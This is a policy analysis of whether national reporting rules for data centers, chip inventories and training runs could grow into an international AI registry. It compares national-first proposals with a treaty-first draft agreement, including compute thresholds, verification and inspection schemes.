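# National data-center reporting rules as a basis for an international registry of AI training runs

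## What a data-center report contains and what a registry would do with it

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model or trains an existing one further. The largest runs use tens of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, sometimes in a data center far from the developer's home country. Since 2023, governments have begun to require, or propose requiring, reports to national authorities on these runs, on the customers who rent computing power, and on where advanced chips are located. It is an open question whether these national records could be joined into an international registry, a common record to which states or companies send declarations. A more ambitious version would add a verification regime, so that others could check that the declarations are true and complete. Countries that host foreign-owned data centers are important because they have legal power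 over buildings and machines that the AI companies' home governments may not be able to reach.

### Why governments count computing power

To learn who is building the most capable AI systems, a government could track data, algorithms, finished models or computing power ("compute"). Most reporting proposals track compute, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons. Large-scale training is detectable because it takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. (A data center with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty.) Chips are physical objects, so a supplier can withhold them, which is much harder to do with an algorithm. Compute also comes in units that anyone can count.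 Finally, a few companies dominate key steps of chip production, so a record of chips can start close to where they are made.

The amount of compute used in training also helps predict how capable a model will be. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, point to scaling laws, the observed pattern that models trained with more compute make smaller prediction errors and tend to become more capable. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, when there is no model to test. Heim and Koessler still call compute an imperfect proxy for risk, because some heavily trained models pose little danger, others may be dangerous with much less training, and better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given level of ability. They would therefore use a compute threshold, the amount above which a rule applies, as a first filter for choosing which models to examine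 more closely. A registry built on compute could help a government make that choice, but the government would need other evidence to judge how dangerous a model is.

### Who is who when a developer rents abroad

Suppose a company in California, the developer, trains a model for sixty days on 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips in a data center in Norway. The Norwegian company that runs the data center is the operator, and Norway is the host state. The developer's subsidiary in London signs the contract, so the customer on the operator's books is British. The operator rents the chips from a leasing company in Luxembourg, the chip owner.

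Norwegian authorities can order the operator to hand over its records and can inspect the building, but they have no comparable power over the developer in California. US authorities can question the developer, but the machines are outside their territory. The information is also split among the companies. The leasing company knows which chips it bought, the operator knows how many of them ran and for how long, and only the developer knows what model was trained. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) notes that companies like the operator already collect a wide range of customer information for purposes like billing, though by design they typically cannot inspect everything a customer does on the machines.

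Simpler arrangements are common. A large technology company that trains in its own data center is developer, operator and chip owner at once, and there is no customer. Other arrangements are more complicated. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) was a know-your-customer (KYC) rule that would have required operators to establish who their customers are. The department proposed it in January 2024 but did not enact it. In one of the rule's worked examples, an American company trains a model for a foreign client on machines in a third company's building, and the American company would have had to file the report.

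### Measuring a run and measuring a stock of chips

Reports state the size of a training run in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on decimal numbers. A run's size is its total number of operations, which is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, measured in operations per second (FLOP/s). Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100, an older chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week.

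There are two usual ways of estimating the total for a run, and the European Commission (2025) sets out both in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act. One starts from the design of the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running the text through the model takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. If the Californian developer trains a model with 450 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, the total is 6 × (4.5 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or about 4.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The shortcut suits "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Many recent models activate only a fraction of their parameters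 for each token, and for those only that fraction goes into the formula.

The other estimate starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is well below 100 percent because the chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. The Commission puts the peak speed of an H100 at 989 trillion operations per second. The Norwegian data center, running 20,000 chips at 40 percent utilization for sixty days (5.184 million seconds), performs about 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

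In a real case, agreement between the two figures would be some evidence, though limited, that they are right, since the developer supplies the inputs to the first and the operator supplies most of the inputs to the second. Utilization is uncertain, and at 30 or 50 percent the second estimate becomes 3.1 or 5.1 × 10²⁵. The Commission accepts any method that the developer believes accurate to within 30 percent, so a reported 4.1 × 10²⁵ could mean anything from about 2.9 to 5.3 × 10²⁵. That is precise enough to sort runs by order of magnitude. The total also depends on what the developer includes. The Commission counts the compute spent on generating non-public synthetic training data, including discarded samples, but excludes failed experiments. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run, pre-training.

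US export rules measure a chip's capacity by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Multiplying by bit length compensates for chips processing short numbers faster than long ones. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800, so the 20,000 chips in Norway have a total of roughly 316 million. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a US rule of November 2026 applies to data centers that provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters in China and certain other countries. That threshold is equal to about 760 H100s. The capacity of a mixed stock of chips can also be expressed in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same capacity. At the speeds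 above, an A100 counts as a little under a third of an H100.

### Three kinds of record

The first kind of record describes training runs. Under the Commerce Department's KYC proposal, an operator would have reported a foreign customer's large run within 15 days, giving the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, the type of chip, the security measures around the finished model and any serious breaches in the previous four years. Developers can supply much more. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that, before releasing a model, they register its number of parameters, the compute used, the amount and origin of the training data, a high-level description of the design and the results of any safety tests. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence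 Models* (2024), also a proposed rule, would have required American developers to report runs of more than 10²⁶ operations planned for the next six months. The run in the Norwegian example would have fallen below that threshold but exceeds the 10²⁵ operations above which the EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" and adds further duties, including notifying the Commission.

Nobody could use a file of training runs to find an undeclared run or to detect a false total, for example if the developer in California reported 5 trillion tokens when it had used 15 trillion.

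Customer records cover the people and companies that rent. The typical fields resemble those that a bank collects: name, address, country of incorporation, owners, means of payment, contact details, and the internet addresses from which the customer logs in. In the example, the operator's file shows a British company, and it would show the Californian one only if the rule also required the operator to record who owns or controls the customer. Rules treat ownership differently. The Commerce proposal defined an owner as an individual with substantial control or at least a 25 percent stake, while the US rule of November 2026 depends on where the customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters.

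Even a perfect customer file doesn't show what the customer did with the chips, since either training a new model or serving an existing one to the public can fill a data center. The file also has no entry when a company uses its own machines. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) raises the possibility of closing that gap by having large technology companies keep similar records of their internal use.

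The remaining kind of report, a chip inventory, records which chips exist, how many there are, where they are, and who holds them. The draft treaty of 2025 would register their location, type, quantity, serial numbers and interconnects. It includes interconnects because the links between chips determine whether they can work together on one large run. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds ownership history, transfers and declared use. In practice, one form may mix the kinds. Under *Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)*, a rule of the US export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), approved foreign data centers can receive advanced chips. In the 2024 version, an approved data center reports twice a year on its current stock of chips, when they arrived and who received them, how it is using the computing power, and which customers use it for what.

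An inventory of chips puts an upper limit on how much computation those chips could have done, but alone it does not show what they computed, and it will not include smuggled chips. At 40 percent utilization, 20,000 H100s can perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, so the declared sixty-day run accounts for a sixth of what the Norwegian data center could have done. The remaining five sixths went to other customers, idle time, or unreported training. This remainder does not appear in the training or customer records, but an authority that also has the inventory can at least ask the operator about it.

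*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) extends this bookkeeping with a "chip use registry", in which operators record whether each workload was training or everyday use, which model and project it was for, and how large it was. Ideally the entries would account for all the chips in the building. An operator could probably still fake such a log, because nobody re-runs the workloads to check the entries, so the paper concludes that the log provides no strong guarantees.

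### Four levels of ambition

At the lowest level, a state keeps a national record for its own purposes. Norway would require reports from data-center operators in the country and use them to learn who trains what there, or to enforce its existing rules. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) made an early case for something similar, a confidential register of models that developers would have to fill in, with a ban on using any large model missing from it. The proposal does not cover data centers.

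Governments could then exchange the reports they collect. For example, Norway could tell the United States that a subsidiary of a Californian company had used 20,000 chips for sixty days, and the United States could compare this with the developer's own report. This requires no new institution, but each government's reporting law must allow it to share the reports. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that allied states begin with technical working groups on what data centers should report and how to share that information.

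A common registry goes further, because everyone files the same fields in the same units with one body. It is especially useful for tracking objects across borders, because a chip that leaves one country's inventory and never appears in another's shows up as a discrepancy. The same paper proposes a registry among the United States and its allies that would give each advanced chip a unique ID and track it from the factory to its destruction. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that chip manufacturers everywhere report their production and sales to an internationally coordinated body.

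The most ambitious level is a verification regime that supports limits, such as a ban on training runs above a certain size. Incomplete national records still give a government information it lacked, but they are not enough here, because a state that accepts a limit on its own developers wants assurance that rivals are keeping to it too, and a forbidden run would be in the gaps. Proposals at this level therefore add inspections and other checks to the declarations. The lower levels may lead only part of the way to this one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes KYC rules as a step toward a chip-use registry, but as unlikely to be applicable to international verification.

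On the national-first path, each state adopts its own reporting rules for the data centers and developers within its reach. States later exchange their records or pool them in a common registry, and may eventually add checks and limits. On the treaty-first path, states first negotiate common limits and the checks that go with them. National reporting follows from the agreement, which sets what each state must collect and who may verify it.

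## The case for starting with national reporting rules

Supporters of starting with national rules argue that a state can require companies on its soil to file reports without waiting for other states, and that the reports are of some use to it even if no treaty follows. By collecting them, the state trains staff and develops forms that work, and companies get used to filing. States with similar rules can then align them so that governments can exchange the records. Much of the argument's appeal is that a state can take each step without knowing whether the next will follow.

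### Legal power over the building

Few countries have a leading AI developer to regulate. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) treats even France and Canada, home to Mistral AI and Cohere, as only boundary cases, because both companies' models fall below its cutoff on estimated compute. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins argue in *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024) that rules on computing power could help states that have no other means of enforcing AI regulation. The United States has legal power over developers, and the EU has power over a market they want to sell in. A smaller country may have neither, but it can directly regulate any data centers it hosts.

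Governments other than the host state can often claim authority over a data center. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of 775 existing and planned data-center projects in 123 countries outside the United States. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, but those projects accounted for 48 percent of the investment. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share of investment was 56 percent. The data end in 2024, and investment is only a rough stand-in for computing power. International law lets a state make demands of its own companies wherever they operate, and both the United States and China have laws that compel their companies to hand over data stored abroad.

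This overlap only slightly weakens the first step of the argument, because two governments can ask the same operator for the same report. The host state doesn't need exclusive control to get it.

### Reports a state can use at home

Companies would have reason to resist a reporting rule whose only benefit was a possible future treaty. Supporters therefore stress how little governments know about AI computing on their own territory. Public sources are poor. Richardson and colleagues searched news articles, government announcements and industry reports but could not identify an operator for 53 percent of the projects they studied. Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed ten experts, three of them from cloud companies, and none could or would say how many chips large cloud companies have at each location, which the companies treat as highly confidential.

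A government may want these facts for reasons unrelated to dangerous models. Finland's foreign minister, Elina Valtonen, compared computing capacity to the essential supplies a country secures in advance so that others can't narrow its choices (*Speech by FM Elina Valtonen at Chatham House, London*). Her concern was security of supply, which she said had nothing to do with the race for frontier AI. She argued that a state should know where its computing power comes from, who controls it and what would happen if it lost access. A chip inventory and a record of owners would provide much of this information.

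McKernon and colleagues make the domestic case for a register of models by pointing out that registers are common in other fields. Company registration gives the authorities and anyone who wants to sue a legally responsible person to contact. EU law requires suppliers to register any chemical they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year. With a model register, officials could likewise find out which models a rule applies to and whom to call in an emergency, and lawmakers would have evidence about whether they need further rules.

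Running a national register would also train officials. McKernon and colleagues want a government agency to run the register with little outsourcing, so that its staff learn to interpret safety tests and can advise the people who write AI policy. They add that an international body would have wider scope, but smaller registers are likely to start earlier because fewer parties have to negotiate over them.

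These benefits last only while the national rules remain in force. All three proposals below cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as an early step to build on. The order required developers to report very large training runs and owners to report large computing clusters. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The United States had about 54 percent of the world's computing capacity, according to an estimate that Richardson and colleagues cite, so an international registry that relied on the order would have immediately lost its source for a large share of its entries.

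### Three proposals and the agreement each one needs

Three proposals develop this path in some detail. The model registry proposed by McKernon and colleagues is the most national in scope. *Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management* (Behrens, Janků and colleagues, 2024) proposes a Global Compute Registry. An Italian think tank, the Istituto Affari Internazionali, invited the paper for Italy's G7 presidency, according to the Centre for Future Generations, which republished it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, which University of Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield wrote in 2024 and posted in July 2025, links national reporting to an international agency and to the chip trade.

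| Proposal | Who reports | What they report | To whom | What would make it international |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKernon and colleagues: model registry | Developers | Facts about each qualifying model, before its public release | A national government agency | Countries align their forms and recognize each other's registrations |
| Behrens and colleagues: Global Compute Registry | Owners of large computing clusters | Location and capacity, changes of possession, users and type of use | An international consortium | Countries join the consortium |
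| Belfield: usage reports, agency and chip agreement | Developers, data centers and chip sellers | Planned training runs, anonymized chip use, chip transfers | National authorities and auditors, with an international agency added later | Exporters deny advanced chips to countries that the agency has not certified |

The model registry requires the least from other countries. McKernon and colleagues propose that it collect only information with a stated purpose and impose no licenses or safety standards. The threshold for inclusion would be just above the most capable models of the time. Developers could group related models into families and would confirm or update their entries twice a year.

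Most enforcement would come through customers. A business that uses a model above the threshold would have to check a public list to confirm that the developer had registered it, or risk a fine. Developers who failed to register could owe a percentage of their annual turnover. The main reason for placing the registry at national level is that a city or province would struggle to impose these requirements and penalties.

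The design rules for interoperability are meant to limit the burden on developers that work in several countries. Each registry would adopt good international standards where they exist and review them every year or two. Governments would make their questions similar enough that registering in several countries takes little more work than registering in one. They could then move to mutual recognition, under which a registration in one country satisfies the duty to register in another. Eventually they might all adopt the same international registry.

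Governments could do nearly all of this without a treaty, but the resulting record has large gaps in its coverage of training runs. Data-center operators file nothing, and developers register before public release, so a model that a company trains and keeps for its own use might never appear.

The Global Compute Registry would cover data centers. Behrens and colleagues reason that most oversight begins when a model is ready for release, and that governments can use compute to monitor development before then. Anyone who possesses a large cluster located or operating in a member state would report its location and capacity. They would also report changes of possession, especially when part of a cluster goes to a non-member state. Owners would verify the identity of anyone they give access to, at home or abroad, and report the type of use, such as training a general AI model, with its expected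 uses and risks.

In the Norwegian example, if "owner" means the company that bought the chips, the leasing company in Luxembourg would have to file, although only the operator in Norway knows the customer. The proposal would need a rule for such chains of contracts.

The International Compute Governance Consortium would run the registry. The G7 countries would help found it, but any country could join, and the members would govern it together. Behrens and colleagues think cohesive international action is impossible without major countries outside the G7, such as China, and suggest working through the G20, which includes China and India. The consortium would publish a yearly report on the world's compute and its likely growth. It would also set and adjust thresholds for high-risk training, and study how the distribution of compute affects poorer regions and the environment. Behrens and colleagues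 hope this work would help lead to a later organization that could deny large amounts of compute to malicious or careless users.

The proposal is national-first in its sequence, because members share information long before they accept any limits. It builds on disclosure rules that the United States and the EU had already adopted. Even so, states would first have to negotiate an agreement, though a smaller one than a cap on training. Before the first report arrives, they would have to found the consortium, decide what counts as a large cluster and bind the owners within their reach.

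Belfield would start with national rules. Developers would notify their government before a very large training run. Over time, the notice could become a risk assessment and perhaps a request for approval. Separately, auditors of the largest data centers would receive continuing, anonymized reports of how the machines are used. One method is to send a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips. If a chip doesn't respond in time, it may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing. Inspectors might later visit to compare the machines with the reports and check for tampering.

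Belfield expects national systems like these to converge because governments don't want other countries to undercut them with weaker rules, and companies don't want to supply slightly different information to a dozen regulators. He saw governments' compute thresholds of around 10²⁶ FLOP as a sign of convergence. The EU's threshold, however, is ten times lower.

An International AI Agency would then set common standards, monitor whether companies and countries meet them, and help countries share in the benefits of AI. It could grow out of the network of government AI safety institutes, whose staff might begin by telling one another when a company plans to start a training run. Monitoring would start with light checks, such as whether companies had published the safety policies they promised, with audits and inspections of data centers added last.

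States would have a material reason to join. Under the proposed Secure Chips Agreement, participating states would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state whose regulation the agency had not found compliant. Belfield thinks this could work because the supply chain is concentrated in very few places, mainly the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Stockpiling would help little, because new generations of chips soon make old ones uncompetitive. A state that lost access could regain it by coming into compliance.

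The preparation would start with a chip registry, which could initially rely on reports from as few as six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. A chain of custody would follow, making the last recorded holder responsible for any missing chip. Random audits would check the records.

The chip agreement is in effect a treaty, because the exporting states would have to agree on what certification requires, who grants it and when to stop sales. The threat to stop sales would be much weaker if a major producer kept selling. For a country that imports its chips, the agreement reverses the national-first path, since other states would agree on the conditions before the importer adopted reporting rules to meet them. Belfield accepts that large importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent this, and that critics could object, as they do to the nuclear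 Non-Proliferation Treaty, that it divides countries into those that may have a technology and those that may not. He thinks an agency of US allies without China is more likely.

### What host states have endorsed

Governments of several host states have recently backed parts of this program. On September 21, 2026, the President of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, signed by leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. The signatories included the leaders of Norway, Ireland, the Netherlands and Singapore, and the foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates. By mid-October the number of countries had passed 30, according to *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026). The signatories want governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They also ask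 UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and "enable verification."

The statement is encouraging for a registry of training runs, but it offers limited support. It does not mention computing power, data centers or reports on training. The shared reports it describes are about incidents, and its thresholds concern what models can do. The leaders also call for coordinated standards and for work on an institution without saying which should come first, so supporters of either path can cite the statement.

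Komaitis would first build testing expertise in many countries and then connect it, because few public bodies can yet test an advanced model independently. He considers the Call's demands for testing, standards and incident reporting essential, but says the new institution "deserves more thought." He draws on the history of internet security. After the Morris worm disrupted much of the internet in 1988, no global authority took charge. Response teams multiplied in different countries and sectors, and in 1990 they gained a forum, FIRST, for sharing information and coordinating. His argument concerns institutes that evaluate models and would need adapting to apply to data-center records.

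These countries' limited computing power also restricts what they could contribute. In June 2026 the Carnegie Endowment estimated that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together had less computing power than one cluster Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana. Australia, whose prime minister signed the Call, had no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation. Host states could still shape the rules for future data centers, and Carnegie expects the countries that host the buildout to influence who controls AI.

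### From aligned rules to exchanged records

The argument is weakest at its last step, from common rules to shared records. The pressures toward common rules are real, but they mostly give governments reason to use the same form, and much less reason to show each other the completed forms. A developer saves money once a dozen regulators accept the same filing, even if those regulators never see each other's records. Mutual recognition could also leave some governments with less information than before. If Norway accepted a developer's registration in the United States as sufficient, it might receive no report of its own and would then depend on American officials to share theirs.

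Confidentiality makes sharing between governments harder. McKernon and colleagues want governments to share registry information across borders, but they would keep most of it closed to the public because entries could reveal trade secrets or help others build dangerous models. A company that trusts the Norwegian authorities with its chip numbers may object to their sharing those numbers with a foreign government, particularly one whose companies compete with it. Norway could settle the matter in advance by writing permission to share into its reporting law, but this would increase resistance to the law.

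*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that a duty to declare every data center above about 5 megawatts could expose sites that run classified government networks. It favors tracking AI chips directly, which would also leave out the many data centers that have none. This would protect ordinary classified networks but could still expose military clusters full of AI chips, which other states would most want to know about.

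The incentives also differ from those in internet security. A response team that warns others about a vulnerability helps protect the networks its own network depends on, and it can expect useful warnings in return. Norway gets no such direct protection from telling the United States who rented 20,000 chips. When an American company operates a data center abroad, the United States can often get the records from the company, so it has less reason to offer its own records in exchange for the host state's. It has most to gain from the host state's records when the operator is not American.

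Access to chips could supply the missing incentive. This makes Belfield's design stronger at this step than the other two, but it is also the part of his design that most resembles a treaty. He also suggests starting more modestly, with allied states sharing limited, aggregated information about data centers and cloud computing jobs. Norway could report how much computing foreign customers had bought in a year without naming any of them. Other governments would learn how fast capacity was growing and where. They would still need the individual entry to check the Californian developer's account of its sixty-day run.

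## The case for negotiating a treaty first

Even if Norway did hand over the individual entry, and it matched the Californian developer's account exactly, the run would go ahead, because neither government has agreed to limit it. People who want a treaty first see this as the main weakness of the national-first path. They believe that some training runs should not happen, and a record of such a run is of little use to a government with no duty or power to stop it.

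The most detailed proposal of this kind is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. They want to prevent the development of superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to build it safely, which they think could take decades. MIRI published a shorter account of the draft, the *Summary*, in May 2026.

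### Why limits would come before records

Scher and colleagues argue that nobody, including regulators and international standards bodies, knows how to make very advanced AI reliably share human values. An official notified of an enormous training run would have no dependable way to tell whether the resulting model would be safe. Waiting until the model is finished could be too late, because governments would then have to control how people ran it as well as how developers trained the next one.

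A treaty's limits also determine what a registry needs to contain. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, so it also has to specify how many chips inspectors can safely ignore. Sixteen H100s, working on 8-bit numbers at half their peak speed, perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second and would need two years to reach 10²⁴. That is slow enough to make cheating impractical, so the draft requires registration only for groups of more than 16 chips. With a ban at 10²⁶ FLOP, the same reasoning would put the cutoff at 1,600 chips. A government that designs its reporting forms before countries agree on a limit may therefore collect the wrong information.

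This argument applies to a registry meant to prevent dangerous training. It doesn't affect the domestic uses of national records, such as finding out who owns a country's computing power.

A national reporting law lets a government check on companies, but rival governments also want to know whether that government is itself hiding chips. Scher and colleagues expect that under a voluntary scheme, China and the United States would each assume the other was concealing some of its chips. Compulsory national reporting would not remove the suspicion, since a state could exempt its own military. Even an honest record could have large gaps, because whoever holds smuggled chips is unlikely to declare them. According to the draft, smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

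Treaty advocates also worry that rules in a few countries would leave developers elsewhere free to carry on. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer might need a couple of years to catch up. A company can also move its work abroad by hiring someone in a second country to operate chips in a third.

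The worry that developers will train elsewhere is much more convincing for limits on training than for reporting rules. A developer that faces a ban in Norway has a strong reason to move its training to another country. Avoiding a reporting rule would mean giving up a working data center to escape some paperwork, though a developer that badly wanted secrecy might do it.

Finally, there may not be time to build up records gradually. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 1,000 chips to train today would take about 37 in three years, and small clusters are far harder to find than large ones. Meanwhile, more chips are spreading around the world, and governments may start to build large secret data centers, which, according to the draft, probably don't exist yet. These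 are reasons to hurry, but treaties are slow too. A host state could pass a reporting law while others negotiated, and chips that it recorded early would be harder to hide later.

### Two governments in charge

Under the draft, an Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. The two governments would set policy and approve the budget by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would keep the records and coordinate monitoring, and the Council would appoint its director-general for four years. Either government could veto the technical body's decisions.

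The Council could admit other countries, but the draft doesn't guarantee them seats. Norway would take on all the duties of membership and might never get a vote. Scher and colleagues defend this by arguing that no agreement is viable without the two leading AI powers, and that a small group can change the rules quickly when the technology changes. They suggest a side arrangement for Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips. Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

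The rules for training depend on the size of the run. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no approval. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the state would have to notify the technical body in advance, estimate the total compute and give access to the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the data center would both have to approve the run in writing. They would check that it used only techniques on an approved list. Once training began, the technical body could ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause.

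Training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal unless the technical body made an exception, for example for medical technology or self-driving vehicles. Further training of an existing model would be illegal above 10²³ FLOP. This limit is lower because developers have already released many powerful models openly. Nobody can recall those models, but governments could try to stop people from improving them substantially.

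The sixty-day run in Norway, at about 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would be 41 times the legal maximum. With 20,000 H100s at 40 percent utilization, the run would pass the monitoring threshold in 21 minutes and the legal maximum in about 35 hours.

The draft would also restrict research on better training methods and more efficient chips. Otherwise, developers could stay under the compute limit and still build steadily more capable models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to keep a compute limit effective for long.

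### What the register would hold, and who would see it

The draft's chip register would cover every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, whether the chips were in one place or linked by a fast network. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

Each state would file its first register of AI chips within 120 days of the agreement taking effect and update it at least every 90 days. The register would list the chips' locations, types, quantities, serial numbers and interconnects. A state would also have to give the technical body 14 days' notice before anyone moved AI chips, even within the country, and wait for approval. Broken chips would stay under the same rules until the technical body certified their destruction.

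An appendix to the draft has a slower timetable. It starts with the largest clusters, which can reach the training limits soonest:

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | When authorities would register such clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
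| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

These times assume 8-bit numbers and 50 percent utilization, which makes them shorter than the Norwegian figures above.

The last row conflicts with the treaty text, which requires states to register every covered cluster within 120 days. The appendix allows two years to find clusters between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents, so many states would be in breach for most of that time. Scher and colleagues mention staggered deadlines as an alternative, though these would give states more opportunity to hide chips. The delay would be tolerable if they are right that relatively few data centers hold the vast majority of AI chips.

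The technical body would pass all the information it received to the United States and China. Norway would in effect send both governments a detailed inventory of the AI chips on its territory, and the draft gives it no comparable right to see theirs. Training code and data would have more protection. The technical body's staff would examine them under supervision, with a log of who had access, and inspectors could not take data from the site. The draft settles who may see the records, which the national-first proposals mostly leave open, but a host state might well refuse its terms.

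### Monitored sites, inspections and countries outside the agreement

States would also have to concentrate the registered chips in declared facilities. Large data centers could stay where they were, under private ownership, if inspectors could monitor them. Owners of clusters below about 1,000 H100-equivalents would generally move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely. The draft suggests that an inspection team should be able to reach any cluster from an international airport within 12 hours. Concentrating the chips would make them easier to disable if a state broke the agreement.

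Inspectors and instruments would monitor the chips continuously, and operators would have to switch off any chips whose use the technical body could not verify. A state that suspected an undeclared site could request a challenge inspection, and the host country would have 24 hours to grant access. Inspectors could make at most 20 such visits to any one country a year.

The two main rivals, the United States and China, would most need these inspections to check each other, but either could block a challenge inspection on its own territory because the Executive Council would have to approve each one by consensus. The other government would then depend on its satellites, its intelligence services and whistleblowers, to whom member states would offer asylum.

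A country outside the agreement would find it hard to get AI chips, because members would normally refuse to sell it the chips or the equipment for making them. Its companies could still rent computing power in member states, where inspectors would monitor the machines. Members could add sanctions and visa bans. If credible evidence showed that a country was trying to build superintelligence, the draft would allow members, as a last resort, to attack its data centers by cyber or military means. Leaving the agreement would take 12 months, during which the departing state would have to give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable.

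*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the text from If Anyone Builds It, explains why these duties go further than those in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Promising not to help others build superintelligence would not be enough, because a single success anywhere could be catastrophic. Members would therefore have to assist reasonable measures to prevent its development, or at least not impede them. A host state that imports its chips would face a choice similar to the one under Belfield's chip agreement, with the added possibility of military force.

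### Milder treaties

An earlier draft treaty for a global compute cap has the same ban at 10²⁴ FLOP but leaves much more to national governments. Each state would regulate AI systems from 10²¹ FLOP up to the ban and report the amount and location of large concentrations of advanced hardware to international authorities. Members would commit to negotiating over an international agency and visits by independent evaluators, and would review the ban at least once a year. No country would have special status. The treaty would take effect 60 days after the second ratification, even if neither ratifier was the United States or China.

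This treaty would set limits before creating records, as its supporters want. But until the later negotiations succeeded, the main evidence that states were keeping to the cap would be their own reports. Scher and colleagues think rivals would not trust these reports.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a conditional treaty instead of a fixed ban. Developers would face audits for runs above a compute threshold, and a network of national AI safety institutes could pause work that it judged too dangerous. National institutions would do much of the work, as they would under a registry based on national reporting rules, but the treaty would also give them an agreed power to act on what they found.

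### Would major powers accept such limits?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, start from the premise that the United States, China and others are investing heavily in AI because it could make a state much more powerful. Treaty advocates can draw little support from history on this point, since *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. It suggests that governments reconsider an international monopoly, which many scholars and policymakers preferred in the early nuclear era. A monopoly on advanced AI would require less invasive monitoring but might erode national sovereignty.

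Scher and colleagues cite many arms-control treaties as precedents. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships. The START I treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union each to phase out more than 4,000 nuclear warheads. These examples show that rivals sometimes accept painful limits and close inspection. But the naval powers kept their fleets, and START I allowed each side 6,000 deployed warheads. Giving up a potentially decisive technology before anyone has it is a much larger concession.

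In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher replies that superintelligence differs from nuclear weapons because it could destroy the country that builds it. A state gains no advantage over its rivals from a system that kills everyone. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, similarly argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. The sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argues that constraints on developing and deploying frontier AI can be verified, reported on and independently audited.

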